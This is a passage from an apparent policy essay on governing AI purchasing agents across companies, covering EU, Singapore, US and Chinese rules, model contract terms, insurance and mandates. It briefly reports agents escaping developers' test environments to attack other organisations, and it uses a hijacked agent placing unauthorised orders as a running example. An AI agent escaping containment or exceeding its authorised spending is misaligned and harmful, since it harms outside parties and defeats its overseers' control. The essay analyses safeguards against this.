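The draft covers five main problems: poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Threats specific to generative AI get about a page, and no heading covers interactions between agents. A provider may also use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in its documentation, so an assessor would have to judge that justification as well as the agent.

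The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, probably won't fill the gap soon. Nannini and colleagues describe 17 standards being prepared for it, on products such as browsers, firewalls and routers, but don't mention one for agents.

### Does the Act cover agents that escape from tests?

The Commission's first big test of how the Act applies to agents involves model developers. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It plans formal proceedings for December, but these could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the questions and was assessing the replies.

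The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this exemption without qualification in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

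The official's interpretation would let regulators act after an escape, but it is poorly suited to preventing one because the developer's duties would begin only after its containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission wins on either argument, AI developers will have a strong reason to contain their tests better, but the supplier will have no new duty to check the buying agent's orders.

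### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's advice on agents is more specific, but compliance is voluntary. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, reached version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, using technical controls and helping users act responsibly. Under the framework, each agent should have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. People should approve irreversible actions, such as payments, and unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.

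IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority generally be non-transferable. If the companies followed this strictly, the sales agent couldn't pass the manufacturer's authority to the carrier's agent, so the manufacturer would itself have to authorise that agent. This would have stopped the crane, but it would also require the manufacturer to deal directly with a company it may never have heard of.

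IMDA recognises that agents are harder to test when they work across organisations, because a company may not be able to inspect the other side's systems. But its advice on outside parties is mainly about vendors. It tells companies to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask for features such as a separate identity token for each agent and logs of its actions. If a vendor can't provide these, the company should consider another product or give the agent less access.

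In one of IMDA's case studies, MSD, a large drug maker, takes the cautious approach of restricting agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's own products by default. This is sensible for an agent that summarises documents, but a buying agent has to deal with outsiders to do its job.

### US purchasing, finance and China

The US government can turn NIST's controls into requirements without a new law on agents. Federal agencies already have to secure their systems with controls from SP 800-53. They could apply a future overlay for multi-agent systems in the same way and require contractors to follow it.

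The Defense Department already does something similar by requiring contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, which NIST derived from SP 800-53. Those contractors must pass the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same information. A contractor that lies about its compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act and have to pay three times the government's loss.

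If the manufacturer sold pumps to the Navy, a similar clause on agents could bind the supplier. It might not bind the carrier, which may see only an address and a date. A clause for agents should therefore apply wherever a company passes on authority, not just where it passes on sensitive information.

Finance has binding rules that resemble the controls in the pump-housing order, though regulators wrote them before today's agents existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit limits. The broker must control those checks itself and can't rely on the customer's software. Firms can still break the rule, as the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012, when its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million.

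Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to include terms on security, help with incidents and termination in their contracts with technology providers. A legislature could similarly require minimum contract terms for agents that spend money and leave companies to negotiate the rest.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are binding, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an agent that only orders parts for its owner is probably outside their scope.

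### What two companies can put in a contract today

The manufacturer and the supplier can agree on contract terms without waiting for a regulator. Both have a reason to do so now, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises companies to assume that the deployer is liable unless a contract assigns liability differently. The table gives example terms, with figures the companies would adjust.

| Subject | Possible term |
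|---|---|
| Accepted identities | The supplier accepts orders only from agents on an agreed list, and checks them with the manufacturer's published keys |
| Spending limits | Each order costs at most €5,000 and carries a signed approval of the exact price from the manufacturer's authorisation service, which enforces the €20,000 daily limit |
| Shared logs | Both companies keep orders, approvals and refusals for two years, and produce them within two working days of a dispute |
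| Revocation | The supplier stops taking an agent's orders within 60 seconds of a warning |
| Incident notice | Each company tells the other within 24 hours of discovering that an agent may have affected it |
| Liability | The manufacturer pays for orders that meet these terms, even if an attacker hijacked its agent. The supplier bears the cost of any others it accepts |

The liability term gives the manufacturer a reason to send revocation warnings quickly and the supplier a reason to act on them quickly. If the manufacturer sends a warning at 10:00:00 and the hijacked agent places an approved €4,800 order at 10:00:40, the manufacturer pays. If the agent places another at 10:01:20, the supplier pays, because it should have blocked the agent by then.

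The contract should also specify when an agent's order is legally binding. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg) treats the validity of agents' autonomous actions as one of the two central legal questions about them. Two companies can avoid much of the uncertainty by agreeing that a correctly signed and approved order binds the manufacturer, regardless of why the model placed it.

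These terms require some technical work, and a small supplier may not have an authorisation service to connect to. Such a supplier could start with a fixed price list, a low limit and a phone number that someone answers.

### When the carrier's agent joins

A contract between the manufacturer and the supplier generally can't impose duties on the carrier, such as producing logs or deleting leaked data. The manufacturer can refuse to reimburse the supplier for an unapproved crane, but the supplier and the carrier will then have to argue about who pays.

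The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the supplier to put the same terms in its contract with the carrier. This has three weaknesses:

- The supplier may be the only company that can enforce those terms, and it may not want to sue a carrier it uses every week.
- If the carrier hires a subcontractor, the clause has to be passed on again, and one company that forgets it breaks the chain.
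- A sales agent that finds a carrier online can book it in seconds, before any lawyer has read the carrier's terms.

The contract could limit the sales agent to carriers that have already accepted the terms, and give the manufacturer a direct right to enforce those terms where the law allows. That would rule out some cheap carriers, but the supplier would know which ones it could use.

As more companies join, a common rulebook works better than separate contracts. Payment card networks use one. A shop doesn't negotiate with every customer's bank, because the banks on both sides of the payment have agreed to the network's rules. Companies that use agents could also agree to one set of controls and one way of settling disputes. Someone would still have to run the scheme and expel members that broke the rules.

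### Insurance

An insurer could refuse to cover the supplier's agent unless the agent met a set of controls, much as AIUC makes insurance available to companies that pass its certification. But many insurers are instead using broad exclusions to avoid covering AI risks. Nannini and colleagues describe this trend and attribute it to agents whose behaviour changes faster than insurers can update their risk estimates.

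Insurance conditions also mainly protect the insurer. If the supplier's policy requires it to block revoked agents within 60 seconds and it takes an hour, the insurer may refuse the claim. A supplier with little money may then be unable to compensate the companies it harmed. A contract that relies on insurance should therefore set a minimum amount of cover and require the supplier to give prompt notice if it loses that cover.

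### Should the law require controls now?

Opponents of early mandates can point to the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a system's boundaries, risks and responsible parties stay fairly clear and stable, and that agents undermine all three assumptions. A law passed now that required a particular kind of token for delegated authority could also become outdated.

A legal deadline can also arrive before the standards that companies need to meet it. The AI Act's main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC had already tried to catch up by skipping the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. They leave comments from the consultation for the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development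 of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee had warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the ombudswoman had asked the Commission on 27 November to be more open about how these standards are developed.

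The costs would be hardest on small companies. Annual testing at €15,000 would take 0.03% of revenue for a carrier with sales of €50 million, but 3% for one with sales of €500,000. The smaller carrier might stop using its agent, or keep using it without telling anyone.

The strongest argument for mandates is that an unsafe agent can harm people who never agreed to deal with it. The supplier saves money by skipping a check, while the manufacturer or a stranger bears some of the loss. Contracts can correct this only between the companies that sign them. Agent developers have also shown little sign of solving the problem voluntarily. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

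On balance, legislatures should start with a few duties that companies owe to outsiders. A company whose agent can spend money or change other organisations' systems should have to name a responsible contact, be able to stop the agent quickly, and notify anyone the agent harms. These duties don't depend on a particular protocol, and even a small carrier could meet them. The law could leave time limits and tests to a standard that experts update, and leave prices, delivery terms and most spending limits to contracts.

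The test for when cybersecurity duties apply also needs to change. Under the AI Act, these duties depend mostly on the field in which a company uses an agent, but the danger to the manufacturer depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only reports when a truck will arrive needs few legal controls, while one that can charge the cost of a crane to another company needs more, even if neither appears on a list of high-risk uses.
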